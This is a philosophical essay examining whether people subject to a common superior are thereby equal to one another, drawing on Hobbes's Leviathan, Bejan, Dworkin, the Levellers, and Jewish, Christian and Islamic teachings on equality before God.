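# Equal subjection to a common superior as a basis for equality among humans

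## What does it mean to be equal under a common superior?

The argument from a common superior is that people who answer to the same superior are therefore equal to one another. A common superior is a single person, body or being with authority or power over every member of a group. The seventeenth-century English philosopher Thomas Hobbes argued this way about subjects under a sovereign, and Jewish, Christian and Islamic writers have done so about human beings under God. The argument would also apply to a superintelligence (an AI system far more capable than any human at nearly all intellectual tasks) if one ever came to rule people.

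Suppose a master employs a steward and ten servants. The master can dismiss any of the eleven, set their hours and overrule whatever they arrange among themselves. The steward runs the house from day to day, handing out tasks, keeping the keys and docking the wages of servants who come late. The master stands in a vertical hierarchy with the other eleven, an inequality between a ruler and the people he rules. The eleven could still have horizontal equality with one another, which requires that none of them be the superior or inferior of any other. The ten servants may well have it among themselves, but the eleven do not, because the steward is the servants' superior.

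The terms "horizontal" and "vertical" come from debates about democracy. In *Equality, Democracy, and Constitution*, a lecture published in 1990, the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin compared political power horizontally, between private citizens, and vertically, between private citizens and officials. He noted that private citizens in a totalitarian dictatorship can be equal on the horizontal comparison, because none of them has any political power. But people also have other kinds of power. Citizens without a vote may still be landlords and tenants, or creditors and debtors, and their shared lack of a vote does not make those relations equal. In the household, the steward can dock the servants' wages even though he has no more say than they do in how the master runs it.

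### Four claims in one phrase

"We are all equal under him" can mean at least four different things.

The claim that people are equal under a common superior can be true by definition. If we pick out the people in a house who are subject to its master, they are all alike in being subject to him. Prisoners and their guards are alike in the same way, since both are subject to the state, but nothing follows from this about how they stand to each other.

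The claim that people are equal under a common superior can be a causal one, meaning that the superior's power removes the power his subjects would otherwise have over one another. For example, a master who forbids the cook to beat the kitchen boy, and can enforce the ban, takes a power away from the cook. Whether the claim is true has to be investigated for each master, because another might find it convenient to let the cook beat the boy.

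A justificatory claim concerns rights. Because all the servants belong to the master, none of them has a right of their own to rule another. If the footman orders the maid about, she can object that only the master has the right to command in this house, and that the footman's age or strength does not give him that right. Her objection is a good one, though it does not stop him. However, the claim rules out only authority that servants assert for themselves. The master can still give one servant authority over another, as he has with the steward. The same reasoning then supports the steward's orders, because they carry the master's right, and the maid cannot object to them as she did to the footman's.

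The final claim is that the differences among subjects look negligible compared with their distance from the superior, but this comparison does not reduce those differences. Suppose, artificially, that power came in units, and that the master had 1,000, the steward ten and each servant one. The steward would be 990 units below the master and each servant 999, which is nearly the same. If the master had a million units, they would look closer still. In both cases, however, the steward has ten times a servant's power, and a servant who loses a day's wages loses just as much. The comparison may still change how people feel. A steward who often thinks about the master may become less proud, and perhaps gentler. But that would be an effect on his conduct, and the comparison alone is not evidence that it occurs.

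Either of these claims can hold without the other. A conqueror may disarm a whole population without having any right to rule it, which makes the causal claim true but leaves the justificatory claim without a basis. The reverse can happen when an absentee landowner has a valid title to an estate where the strong do as they like.

### Why the inference fails

In its simplest form, the argument is that because a superior has power over two subjects, A and B, neither subject has power over the other.

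The conclusion does not follow. If S is the master, A the steward and B a servant, both premises are true, but so is P(A, B). The premises describe only how A and B each stand to S, so they are compatible with all four ways A and B might stand to each other: neither has power over the other, A has power over B, B has power over A, or each has power over the other. The same is true of larger groups. S can be placed on top of any pyramid of ranks, such as an army or a caste order, and every member will be under S without any change to the ranks below.

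Subjects can share a superior because one of them ranks above another. Suppose power passes down a chain, so that a master who has power over a steward also has power over the servants the steward commands. If S is the master, A the steward and B a servant, then P(S, A) and P(A, B) together imply P(S, B). The servant is under the master because she is under the steward, so her subjection to the master can hardly be proof that the steward is her equal.

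Roman slavery provides a real example of such a chain. A tablet found in London, from the late first century AD, records the sale of a slave girl called Fortunata. *Serviles Personae in Roman Law* (Pelloso 2018) explains that the buyer, Vegetus, was himself a slave of Montanus, who was in turn a slave of the Emperor. Roman slaves could legally own nothing, but masters often let a trusted slave manage money and goods, and with the master's consent he could acquire slaves of his own. The slave of a slave was called a *vicarius*. Montanus, Vegetus and Fortunata were therefore all slaves ultimately under the Emperor, but Fortunata was also under the other two.

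Horizontal equality, in the sense used here, requires that neither person have power over the other, so it rules out cases where each has power over the other. Suppose the steward can dock the maid's wages and the maid, who has seen him stealing wine, can get him dismissed. Neither ranks above the other, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Egalitarianism* (2025) treats mutual domination as inegalitarian even though the two parties in a sense relate equally. It notes that the philosopher Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen disagrees.

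### What would close the gap

Adding the premise that nobody except S has power over anyone would repair the argument. Since neither A nor B is S, P(A, B) and P(B, A) would then both be false. But this premise practically restates the conclusion. It also makes S unnecessary to the proof, because if A and B have no power over each other, they are equal in that respect whether or not they have a superior. The superior matters to the argument only if he is the reason his subjects lack power over one another, so it helps to ask where such power could come from.

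A's power over B either is independent of their common superior, S, or comes through S. If it comes through S, its source is the rules S lays down, an office S has granted, or what A can get S to do. Each of these sources requires its own condition.

Exclusive subjection means being subject to one superior and no one else, so it rules out subjection to power that is independent of that superior. A servant cannot have a second employer, and the footman cannot use physical force to command other servants, nor can the cook use the maid's debt to command her. This condition is demanding because the master must keep his subjects from mastering one another, as well as claim to be their only master.

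To be equally subject, people must be under the same superior and also on the same terms. If a master lets the steward's sons strike the servants but forbids the servants to strike back, they are all under him, but on different terms. Even a rule worded to apply to everyone can set different terms. "Whoever holds the keys may search the other rooms" applies to everyone in the house, but it lets only the steward search, because only he holds the keys.

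Next, no deputy may have lasting power of his own. A deputy is a subject who exercises some of the superior's power over other subjects, and any human ruler with more than a handful of subjects needs deputies. The realistic demand is therefore that their power be borrowed, limited and easy to take back. In *Leviathan* (1651; 1909 edition), Hobbes insisted on something like this for subordinate bodies within a state, whose representatives have only as much power as the sovereign allows them. Limits do not remove the inequality, though. A steward who may dock at most one day's wages still has that power over the maid while he is steward. If the job rotated monthly among the eleven, they would be equal over each full round of eleven months but unequal at any given time. Whether that is good enough depends on how much one objects to temporary inequality.

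The last condition is that no subject has special influence on the superior. The valet who shaves the master every day may have no office or privilege under the rules, but if a word from him can get the maid dismissed, he has power over her. Dworkin's lecture distinguishes between the *impact* and *influence* of voters, and the distinction also fits this case. A person's impact is the difference he can make on his own, by voting for one decision rather than another, while his influence also includes the difference he can make by leading others to decide as he does. Under an absolute master, no servant has any impact, but some may have much more influence than others.

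Dworkin himself did not think equal influence was an attractive ideal. He saw nothing wrong in itself with some citizens carrying more weight because they have studied harder or led admirable lives. Perhaps a master may likewise listen to his wisest servant. But the last condition is there to establish whether the servants have power over one another, and a servant who gained such power fairly still has it. The two settings also differ. Citizens who dislike where an eloquent neighbour is leading the others can argue back and vote against him, but the maid can persuade only the master, whom the valet sees before she does.

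### What kind of equality it would be

If all four conditions hold, the servants have no power over one another. What sort of equality have they then gained?

Relational egalitarianism is the view that equality is chiefly about how people relate to one another, and only derivatively about how much each person has. Its best-known statement is Elizabeth Anderson's *What Is the Point of Equality?* (1999), which argues against "luck egalitarians", who think equality aims to compensate people for undeserved bad luck. For Anderson, the negative aim of egalitarian justice is to end oppression, and the positive aim is a community in which people relate as equals. Two people are equals when each accepts an obligation to justify their actions by principles acceptable to the other, and when they take it for granted that they will consult and recognise each other. Nobody has to grovel to be heard, and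 equals "do not live at the mercy of others' wills". The distribution of goods still matters, because great differences in wealth can put some people at the mercy of others.

The four conditions meet only part of that standard, even among the servants. Two servants who have no power over each other may also have no regard for each other, and may never feel that they owe each other a reason for anything. All the servants also live at the master's mercy. Relational egalitarians disagree about how far equality depends on power and how far on social standing, so they may describe this household differently.

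The word "equal" is also ambiguous, as the political theorist Teresa Bejan has pointed out in her work on seventeenth-century England. Progressive Geographies' *Teresa M. Bejan, First Among Equals* (2026), a notice of her book on the subject, asks whether equality means that people are all the same, so that the same standards should apply to everyone, or that their differences similarly deserve respect. Bejan calls the older idea equality as indifference. People are equal in this sense because a judge or ruler disregards the differences between them, which doesn't imply that they have high worth. A carrier who charges by weight treats a crate of books and a crate of nails as equals without implying that either is valuable.

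Parity is having enough worth to be treated as a peer, despite differences. The English jurist Edward Coke, in a part of his *Institutes* published posthumously in 1642, explained that every nobleman was a peer to every other, even though dukes ranked above barons. Parity therefore tolerates a good deal of inequality among peers, whereas indifference overlooks it, but parity also requires each peer to have some worth.

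Servants have equality as indifference when their master cannot tell them apart, and parity when he thinks each of them fit to be heard. The comparative claim, that differences among subjects look negligible to a superior far above them, can support at most equality as indifference, because it does not show that any of the subjects is worth much.

The political philosopher Nikolas Kirby draws a distinction that cuts across this one, between two things philosophers mean when they write that all human beings are equals. Some mean equal worth, which is the idea that each person's good has equal moral significance. Others mean equal authority, which is the idea that no person is by nature under the authority of anyone else. In the household, a master could accept either idea without the other. A kind master might count the maid's happiness exactly as much as the steward's and conclude that everyone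 will be happiest if the steward gives the orders. That respects equal worth but leaves the maid under the steward's authority. Another master might hold that no servant has a natural right to command another, yet not care about any of them.

The justificatory claim, that no subject has a title of his own to rule another, is a claim about equal authority, but an unusual one because it applies only to the subjects and not to their master. If nobody is naturally under anybody else's authority, the master must explain how he came to be in charge. He might say that the servants consented, which is roughly Hobbes's answer for sovereigns. Or he might say that he is not one of the beings among whom equal authority holds, which a god can say more easily than a human master can.

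## How does Hobbes make subjects equal under a sovereign?

Hobbes wrote *Leviathan* (1651) in Paris, as an exile from the English Civil War. He put much of the blame for the war on men who thought themselves better than their neighbours, including nobles, clergymen and gentlemen politicians. His remedy was a sovereign, a person or assembly with undivided power over everyone else in the state. He argued that people could live together as equals under this common superior, but not without one.

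### Equality without a superior

In chapter 13 of *Leviathan*, which describes life without government, Hobbes writes that "Nature hath made men so equall, in the faculties of body, and mind" that nobody's abilities entitle him to a benefit that others may not claim too. His best evidence is that even the weakest person can kill the strongest, by stealth or with the help of friends. He also jokes that everyone seems content with his share of wisdom, and that there is ordinarily no better sign of a fair division.

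The political theorist Kinch Hoekstra, in his chapter of *Hobbes Today* (2013), edited by S. A. Lloyd, finds these arguments too weak to prove that people are equal, and collects passages in which Hobbes denies it. Hobbes takes human nature to consist of strength, experience, reason and passion, and writes that people have all four unequally. Hoekstra also argues that people can be unequal even if anyone can kill anyone. He imagines that Alpha has a six in ten chance of killing Gamma, and Gamma a four in ten chance of killing Alpha. If they have some idea of these odds, Alpha will tend to advance and Gamma to retreat, and a pattern of dominance may follow. James Tyrrell, a critic writing in 1692, used the example of Pope Adrian IV, who was said to have choked on a fly in his drink. Tyrrell wrote that if the power to kill makes equals, a fly that did this on purpose would be the Pope's equal.

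The killing argument shows that nobody is strong enough to be safe. Suppose Alpha is so strong that he has only a one in ten chance of dying in any fight. If he has to fight every day, he is more likely to be dead than alive after a week, because his chance of surviving seven fights is 0.9^7, or about 0.48. So the strong have a reason to want a government, just as the weak do, but sharing that desire does not make them equals.

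Hoekstra thinks Hobbes's firmest claim of natural equality, that "all men equally, are by Nature Free", is about right rather than ability. It means that nobody is born owing obedience to anyone else. Roman lawyers and Christian theologians had taught much the same for over a thousand years, and most of them did not object to kings or even to slavery. They used original freedom to explain how people had come under their superiors through their own choices or sins. Hobbes uses it similarly, to show that a right to rule can come only from the people who are ruled.

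Without a ruler, this equality leads to war. If two people want the same field and each thinks he has a chance of getting it, both will try. Hobbes calls this "equality of hope in the attaining of our Ends". Each then has reason to distrust the other and to strike first. The chapter's marginal notes give the same sequence, from equality to "diffidence", which then meant distrust, and from diffidence to war. People also fight over their reputations, and "a word, a smile, a different opinion" can start a quarrel. Hoekstra points out that none of this requires people to have equal abilities, only to compete as if they were equals.

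### What it means to acknowledge an equal

Chapter 15 sets out most of Hobbes's laws of nature, which are rules that reason recommends to anyone who wants peace. The ninth is "That every man acknowledge other for his Equall by Nature", and he calls breaking it pride. Hobbes argues that this law applies even if nature has made people unequal, because those who think themselves equal "will not enter into conditions of Peace, but upon Equall termes".

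"Acknowledge" is therefore an odd word, since we normally acknowledge things that are true. Hoekstra explains it through the Latin verb *agnoscere*, which Hobbes used for the same law in *De Cive* (1642). In Roman law, the verb meant accepting a duty or a relationship. A man who acknowledged a son in this sense might be recognizing his natural child or adopting someone else's. Likewise, when I acknowledge you as my equal, I grant you a standing, whatever I privately think of your talents. Hoekstra calls the statement "You are my equal" a "peace claim", as opposed to a truth claim. He admits this is awkward, because if you ask me directly whether I think you are my equal by nature, Hobbes seems to want me to say yes even when I don't think so.

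On this reading, evidence that people differ in strength or intelligence cannot refute Hobbes's equality. But this kind of equality exists only as long as people keep granting it.

Subjects also have to show that they accept one another as equals. Bejan (2023), in *Hobbes and Hats*, argues that acknowledging equals is a social practice as well as a profession of belief. The eighth law of nature forbids people to declare contempt for one another "by deed, word, countenance, or gesture". On Bejan's reading, the ninth adds a positive duty to give others the signs of respect that are customary between equals. In seventeenth-century England, it was well understood that a man took off his hat to a superior but could keep it on among equals.

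Two further laws in the chapter turn this attitude into something closer to a constitution. The tenth forbids anyone who enters into peace to insist on keeping a right that he would not let everyone else keep. The eleventh requires equality as indifference from anyone whom others trust to judge between them. He must "deal equally between" the parties, and if he favours one because of who that person is, he commits what Hobbes calls "acception of persons".

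### Why the equals need a superior

Without a government, nobody enforces the laws of nature. If I treat you as an equal and you take advantage of it, I have only made myself easier to rob. All agreements have this problem, and Hobbes writes in chapter 17 of *Leviathan* that without the sword they are "but words".

In the same chapter, Hobbes asks why people cannot live peacefully without a government, as bees and ants do. His first answer is that people are always competing for honour. Someone whose pleasure lies in comparing himself with others "can relish nothing but what is eminent". Two people who want the same field can divide it, but they cannot each rank above the other, however rich they both become. If people had to uphold equality by themselves, each would have to decide when somebody else was claiming too much, and each would be a poor judge.

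The philosopher Philip Pettit has objected that Hobbes assumes that only superiority can satisfy people, when perhaps they would settle for equal standing if they could get it. Bejan replies that equal respect would be precarious even among people who wanted only that. When everyone has a claim to equal respect, everyone watches for signs of getting less, and such signs are easy to find. For example, a neighbour who fails to return a greeting may feel contempt or may just be short-sighted.

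Bejan's reply seems the better defence of Hobbes, since it does not require everyone to be vain. But it shows only that equals who are quick to take offence need an umpire, and an umpire does not need unlimited power. To justify unlimited power, Hobbes relies on a separate argument that the powers of government are useless when divided. A ruler who controls the courts but not the army cannot enforce their judgments, and one who cannot raise money cannot keep an army. He thought the English had fought a civil war because they believed these powers were split between the King, the Lords and the Commons. Someone who thinks divided governments can keep the peace may accept everything Hobbes says about honour and still reject his all-powerful sovereign.

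A covenant creates the sovereign. Hobbes writes it out as a speech that each person might make to every other: "I Authorise and give up my Right of Governing my selfe". The speaker gives this right to a particular man or assembly, on condition that the listener does the same "in like manner". The terms are identical for all. A baron gives up the same right as his ploughman, and those who voted against the chosen sovereign are as bound as those who voted for him. The subjects may not make a new covenant to obey somebody else without the sovereign's permission. The covenant therefore establishes, at least in theory, both equal and exclusive subjection, two of the four conditions that an argument from a common superior has to meet.

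Hobbes gives his best-known statement of this equality in Chapter 18, *Of the Rights of Sovereigns by Institution*. Servants in the presence of their master are "equall, and without any honour at all", and so are subjects in the presence of their sovereign. Some subjects may shine more than others when they are out of his sight, but in his presence "they shine no more than the Starres in presence of the ...".

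Taken alone, this image supports only a claim about how subjects compare with their ruler. Stars remain unequally bright when the sun outshines them, and Hobbes allows that subjects shine unequally out of the sovereign's sight. Hoekstra finds a more solid claim behind the image. In a commonwealth, each subject is slightly vulnerable to every other subject and extremely vulnerable to the sovereign, so natural advantages of strength or cunning no longer matter much. If Alpha kills Gamma, the sovereign can hang him, however good a fighter he is. This causal claim is fairly plausible about violence but less so about wealth. A sovereign who protects everyone's property also protects the landlord's, and with it the landlord's hold over a tenant who has nowhere else to live.

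Chapter 30 gives the comparison with the sun a more practical meaning. Hobbes writes there that the inequality of subjects "has no more place in the presence of the Soveraign" than the inequality between kings and their subjects has before God, and he locates this presence in "the Courts of Justice". A duke who beats a cobbler must answer for it as anyone else would. He should even be treated more harshly, because Hobbes holds that high rank makes a crime more serious. Hobbes thinks the honour of great persons has value only if they help those below them.

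Hobbes gives a political reason for equal justice and doesn't appeal to the dignity of ordinary subjects. He argues that "Impunity maketh Insolence; Insolence Hatred", and that people who hate the great will try to pull them down even if the state falls too. Equal justice therefore protects the sovereign as well as ordinary subjects, which gives a prudent sovereign a motive to provide it. The motive is weaker where those subjects are too frightened or scattered to rebel.

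### The hats in the frontispiece

The frontispiece of *Leviathan*, etched by the French printmaker Abraham Bosse, shows a crowned giant rising over a landscape, whose body is made up of hundreds of small people. They have their backs to the reader and look up at the giant's face, and nearly all the men are wearing hats. At the time, a man who kept his hat on before his king was at best being rude and at worst committing treason. The hats are surprising because Hobbes defends absolute sovereignty and forbids insults in the book.

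Bejan argues that the hats are deliberate. Bosse also drew a version for the manuscript copy that Hobbes gave to his pupil, the future Charles II. In that version the figures face outwards, bareheaded and apparently awestruck. A prince would have disliked seeing a crowd of commoners in hats. A few men in the printed version are bareheaded too, and they kneel at the giant's elbow while the other men stand. One of those kneeling wears a priest's surplice, and Bejan takes the group for the sovereign's ministers.

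In Bejan's explanation, the giant is the state, an artificial person whom the subjects make up together, rather than a king with his subjects in front of him. The sovereign is whoever acts in that person's name. The men keep their hats on because they would otherwise be taking them off to themselves, and because they are one another's equals, as the ninth law requires. From a normal distance the figures look much the same, and only a close look reveals a soldier's helmet, some women's bonnets or the kneeling priest. She sees in this a picture of equality as indifference, in which the differences remain but are not visible from where the sovereign stands.

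It is uncertain how much of this Hobbes intended, because nobody knows how closely he supervised the design. Bosse also often drew men in hats, and most of the gentlemen in his 1629 series of prints of men seen from behind wear them. But Bejan points out that he had always shown men bareheaded before royalty, so somebody probably asked him to do otherwise here. She thinks it was Hobbes, which is reasonable but unproven. After abolishing the monarchy, Parliament had put its own members on the new Great Seal of the Commonwealth with their hats on. This could have been a political model for the picture, and London readers may have thought of it first. The argument depends little on the picture, since the ninth law is in the text.

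### Levelling up and levelling down

Taking off one's hat to superiors was a contentious matter in 1651 because radicals had been refusing to do it. The best known were the Levellers, a London movement of the later 1640s. One of their leaders, John Lilburne, refused to kneel or take off his hat before the House of Lords. Another, Richard Overton, told Parliament to show the greatest peers no more respect than it showed cobblers, tinkers and chimney-sweeps.

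Like Hobbes, the Levellers wanted the law to disregard rank and disliked people who gave themselves airs. But Bejan sharply contrasts the Levellers' proposal to raise commoners to the rank of peers with Hobbes's wish to bring everybody down. The Levellers held that every freeborn Englishman had by birth the standing that lords had kept for themselves, including the right to stand in court with his hat on. In *The Elements of Law*, his first political treatise, Hobbes describes subjects as sharing an "equal estate" of subjection that is as absolute as the subjection of servants.

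Hobbes would have refused the Levellers' programme because, according to Bejan, he would have expected a nation of lords to behave as lords did. Noblemen were quick to take offence and ready to fight over precedence, and if every man had a nobleman's dignity to defend, there would be more offence and more fighting. Hobbes was also wary of people who attack rank by showing contempt for those who hold it. Somebody who looks down on a bishop places himself, for the moment, above the bishop, and Hobbes feared that such people would become an aristocracy of the righteous. The men of the frontispiece are safer because they look at the sovereign and so have less reason to compare themselves with each other.

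The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron thinks the danger is illusory, because people can have the legal protections that nobles once enjoyed without acquiring the nobles' arrogance. Experience since Hobbes's day mostly supports Waldron. In many countries every citizen now has a right to a fair trial and to respectful treatment by officials, and citizens rarely fight over precedence. However, these countries also have effective police and courts, and Hobbes would have credited the peace to them. But the countries generally have no absolute ruler.

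Hobbes starts from equal subordination, as Roman law did, but he demands rather more than the Romans, since he wants the rich and the poor to receive the same justice and the proud to stop acting proudly. Roman law held that everyone was equally subordinate to the emperor, but nobody concluded that everyone should get equal treatment. The historian David Wootton gives this example in *The invention of equality* (Engelsberg Ideas, 2026), a review that reports Bejan's argument that the Leveller Lilburne invented egalitarianism. Her book, *First Among Equals* (October 2026), treats the Levellers as the real break with the past. She holds that earlier doctrines of equality were never egalitarian, and that scholars misread them when they accuse the thinkers behind them of failing to follow their own logic.

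Edward Hyde, Earl of Clarendon, a royalist statesman and former friend of Hobbes, thought even this degree of equality went much too far. In his attack on *Leviathan*, published in 1676, he complained that Hobbes had flattered the common people's love of the word "equality", by which they meant only "keeping on their hats". He called Hobbes "a faithful Leveller" who wanted no man to have privileges by birth, and accused him of publishing this just when the nobility were suffering every kind of contempt.

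Clarendon understood the book's threat to his own class, although he had his dates slightly wrong, since the army had crushed the last Leveller mutiny in 1649, and he mistook Hobbes's remedy, which was obedience. If nobody is naturally another's superior, an earl cannot claim precedence because of his blood or ancestors, but only because the sovereign has granted it. Hobbes's argument therefore removes one kind of rank, the kind that a subject holds in his own right.

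### Do the ranks come back?

Hobbes complicates this equality by letting the sovereign grant ranks, a right he says no sovereign can do without. He argues that people value themselves too highly and others too little, so they need a public measure of each person's worth. The sovereign therefore gives out titles, decides the order of precedence and lays down "what signes of respect" subjects must show one another, even at private meetings. Hobbes calls lords, earls, dukes and princes the sovereign's creatures.

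A superior can apparently end competition for honour in two ways. He can refuse to let anyone rank above anyone else, or he can settle the ranking himself, so that nobody has to fight for a place in it. Hobbes's argument, in which this competition was supposed to be the reason equality needed a superior, supports the second at least as well as the first. Two earls who might have fought over who should enter a room first can consult the official order of precedence and go in peacefully, but the cobbler will still go in last. A superior who keeps the peace this way has taken away his subjects' power to rank themselves, which falls well short of making them equal.

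A Hobbesian might answer that the sovereign can revoke the ranks it grants. Bejan notes that Hobbes borrowed from the lawyer John Selden's *Titles of Honor* (1614) to show that titles were discretionary rewards for service, which the sovereign could take back. An earl who can lose his title has a reason to obey the sovereign, but it is less clear whether this helps the cobbler. The cobbler cannot revoke the title, and he must take off his hat to the earl for as long as the sovereign is content with the earl's services, possibly for decades.

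A better answer is that rank doesn't count before the law. A cobbler can take an earl to court and expect the judge to ignore the title, and an earl who knows this has less power over cobblers outside court too. But this protection depends on impartial judges, and the judges are the sovereign's deputies and may well be the earl's friends. Nor does it stop the earl from doing anything the law allows. Hobbes disapproves of great men who treat their inferiors barbarously, but he also disapproves of humble men who are "sawcie" to their betters, so he plainly expects differences of rank to remain.

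Bejan does not think this makes Hobbes inconsistent. Hobbes objects to ranks that are said to be natural, not to ranks the sovereign creates. A subject who bows to a duke is honouring the sovereign who gave the duke his rank. This position is coherent, and it may even make bowing less humiliating. But the cobbler is still below the duke, just as the maid was below the steward, whose orders carried the master's authority.

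Women do worse under Hobbes's sovereign than cobblers or earls, although his natural equality seems to include them. Hobbes says in *Leviathan* that a man and a woman do not always differ enough in strength or prudence to settle without a fight which of them should rule, and that where no law governs marriage, authority over a child belongs first to its mother. *Equality and Unsociability* (2023) accordingly takes rough natural equality to cover all adult men and women. Hoekstra is more cautious, because Hobbes also indicates that men are more likely to subdue women than the reverse.

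Once there is a commonwealth, however, its laws usually put fathers in charge of families. Hobbes doesn't object to this, and he explains it by saying that fathers founded most commonwealths. The frontispiece also shows men ranking above women. Men of the period showed respect by baring their heads and women by covering theirs, so the women in bonnets are deferring while the men around them are not. Bejan suggests that this helped make equality bearable for the men, since most people can accept not ranking first if they are sure they won't rank last. With women below them, men who counted for nothing before the sovereign could still feel superior to someone.

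The inequality between husbands and wives in a commonwealth is awkward for Hobbes because he cannot attribute it to nature. By his own account, it comes from the commonwealth's laws, so a common superior either created it or chose to enforce it. A sovereign could abolish it, but nothing in Hobbes's argument obliges him to unless wives become as dangerous to the peace as insulted commoners.

### Are subjects the authors of their own subjection?

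The sovereign is above all his subjects and has promised them nothing, because they covenant only with one another. Yet Hobbes denies that they have grounds for complaint, because in the covenant each of them authorises everything the sovereign will do. If I authorise somebody to act for me, his acts count as mine. Since nobody can wrong himself, Hobbes concludes that a sovereign cannot wrong a subject. The sovereign may act wickedly, which Hobbes calls "iniquity", but he does the subject no "injury", by which Hobbes means a violation of the subject's rights. Hobbes applies this even to a rebel who is killed for his rebellion, whom he considers the author of his own punishment.

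If this is right, subjects are in some sense under their own will as well as the sovereign's. Claire Finkelstein, in another chapter of *Hobbes Today*, writes that Hobbesian subjects "legislate for themselves through the person of the sovereign", and she sees this as an early version of Immanuel Kant's idea that moral agents give laws to themselves.

Hobbes also used authorisation to argue against a doctrine popular with Parliament's supporters, that a king is greater than each of his subjects but less than all of them together. He called this absurd because the people exist as one person only through the sovereign who represents them, so their power and his are the same. Bejan infers that Hobbes's sovereign is the equal of the people as a whole. But the sovereign is still greater than each individual subject, so this equality does not help any particular person, such as someone facing prison.

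If I authorise an agent to sell my house, I can normally set a minimum price and dismiss him if he ignores it. Hobbes's subjects can do neither, because they have authorised all the sovereign's actions in advance and cannot withdraw that authority without his permission. They are like servants who have signed a paper accepting every order their master gives as their own. The master can still dismiss any of them, and the paper's only effect is that they cannot call it unfair.

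Hobbes also accepts consent given under threat of death. A conqueror who spares his enemies' lives on condition that they submit becomes their sovereign as fully as one they had elected, and they authorise his acts in the same way. If a man can authorise a ruler who is threatening to kill him, then we learn very little about their relative standing from the fact that he authorised the ruler's power.

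Finkelstein argues that subjects keep more than this, because they never surrender the right to judge whether their sovereign is serving the purpose for which they gave him power. They should not reconsider every law, but if the laws as a whole defeat that purpose, they must reject his authority. Hobbes does say that subjects' duties end when a sovereign can no longer protect them. But anything stronger is hard to reconcile with Chapter 18, where he says that the sovereign cannot breach the covenant and that the majority may justly destroy a dissenter who refuses to go along with them. Even on Finkelstein's reading, each subject has to judge alone, and the sovereign still controls the army.

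Authorisation implies, as a conqueror's brute force could not, that the sovereign is not a better kind of being than his subjects. Hoekstra raises the case of a king whose footman could poison him or whose chambermaid could stab him in his sleep. If the ability to kill makes people natural equals, then the king and his servants are natural equals too, and Hoekstra thinks Hobbes would accept this. The king is above them because of an arrangement that people made. Subjects who believe this can obey their ruler without thinking him worthier than they are. For anyone who cares about the attitudes that rulers and subjects have towards each other, that is an improvement on a king who rules by superior blood, although it does not reduce the ruler's power.

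The sovereign can also be an assembly, which in principle could include every subject. Hobbes remarks that nobody is dull enough to think the people of Rome made a covenant with the Romans. A citizen of such a state would be less clearly beneath his ruler than a king's subject is, because he would vote on what the ruler did. But he and the king's subject would be equally authors of their sovereigns' acts. The gap between ruler and ruled is narrower in the assembly because of the vote, and a king's subject has only his authorship.

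## Does equality before God make people equal to one another?

Hobbes wrote that rank has no more place in the sovereign's courts than the inequality between kings and subjects has before God. He could expect his readers to accept the comparison, because Christians had been saying for over a thousand years that God disregards rank, and Jews and Muslims had similar teachings. But believers have argued from God to human equality in two ways, which are easy to confuse because the same writers often use both.

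One argument treats God as a judge who applies the same standard to everyone, whatever their position in the world, so they are all equal before him. This equality can leave their ranks among themselves unchanged. An examiner who marks scripts without seeing the names treats the school captain and the youngest pupil alike, but the captain is still captain after the exam. The other argument treats God as a master or owner. People belong to God, so they cannot also belong to one another. Similarly, a man may not saddle his neighbour's horse, even if he rides much better than the owner.

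### A judge who ignores rank

In the tenth chapter of Acts, the apostle Peter visits Cornelius, a Roman centurion, and concludes that God is "no respecter of persons" (King James Version). "Person" here means someone's outward position, such as birth, wealth or office. Peter was thinking mainly of nationality, having realised that a Gentile who feared God and did right was as acceptable to God as a Jew. God still distinguishes, on this view, between those who fear him and those who don't. The Quran similarly ranks people by piety rather than birth. In verse 49:13, God tells people that he made them all from one man and one woman, and that the noblest of them in his sight are the most pious.

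Gregory the Great, pope from 590 to 604, applied the idea of equality before God to people with power in his commentary on the Book of Job. Job claims that he never refused to go to judgment with his servants when they had a complaint against him. Gregory explains that Job, in whose presence princes fell silent, saw himself as "a servant under the real Lord" and so did not think himself above other servants (translation at Lectionary Central).

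Gregory then writes that "all of us men are equal by nature", but he adds at once that God's secret appointment has set some people over others. In his view, people differ in merit, and some need others to govern them because of their faults. So although natural equality could be used to argue against mastery, he teaches it to masters as a cure for pride. In a passage quoted in CBE International's *Equality and Pastoral Rule*, he tells superiors to find their joy "not in ruling over men, but in helping them".

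He also thinks it unnatural to want an equal to fear you, since God gave human beings dominion over animals and not over each other. But he makes a large exception for subjects who do not fear God. A ruler may frighten them for their own good, because in that respect he is ruling beasts. The ruler also decides which subjects the exception covers.

Job's servants do benefit, because they can bring a complaint and he will answer it. But this depends on Job, and if he changed his mind, they could only wait for God to take it up with him. An essay in Time magazine on the history of the phrase "all men are created equal" notes that Gregory himself owned slaves and had no intention of challenging slavery.

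The image of coins bearing one stamp shows how little equality before God could imply about equality among people. When asked about paying taxes, Jesus had his questioners look at the emperor's portrait on a coin and told them to give Caesar what was Caesar's and God what was God's. Tertullian, a Christian writer in Carthage around the year 200, took what was God's to mean people, who carry God's image as the coin carries Caesar's. In the text at Logos Virtual Library, he tells his readers to give money to Caesar and "to God yourself". The comparison is about whom people belong to, and two coins can belong to the same emperor but differ in value. Later Christians explicitly combined a common stamp with unequal rank. Shortly after the execution of Charles I, an English judge remarked that all men were originally of one "Substance, Mould and Stamp", but that they had found it fitting to have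 degrees and subordination among them.

The rabbis used the coins differently. *Mishnayos Sanhedrin Perek 4 Mishnah 5*, from the law code compiled around the year 200, gives the warning that judges must deliver to witnesses before a capital trial. The judges explain that God created Adam alone so that nobody could tell another person, "My father is greater than your father". They add that when a person stamps many coins with one seal, the coins are all alike, but God has stamped everyone with the seal of Adam and no two people are the same. They conclude that each person should say that the world was created for him.

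The judges want witnesses to see how much would be lost if the accused died, so this is more than equality as indifference. Shared descent also undermines one excuse for rank, since nobody has a better first ancestor than anyone else. But that argument depends on everyone descending from Adam. If God had made several first couples, he would be just as far above all their descendants, but some of them could boast of their ancestry. The text is also limited in this version, because its famous sentence that whoever destroys one soul has destroyed a world refers to a soul "from the Jewish people", although some manuscripts leave those words out.

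### Why the ranks survived

In the thirteenth century, Thomas Aquinas asked in the *Summa Theologiae* whether people would have been equal if Adam and Eve had never sinned. He thought they would not, because people would still have differed in sex and age, and some would have become wiser or better than others by trying harder. He also thought the climate or the stars would have made some people stronger and more beautiful.

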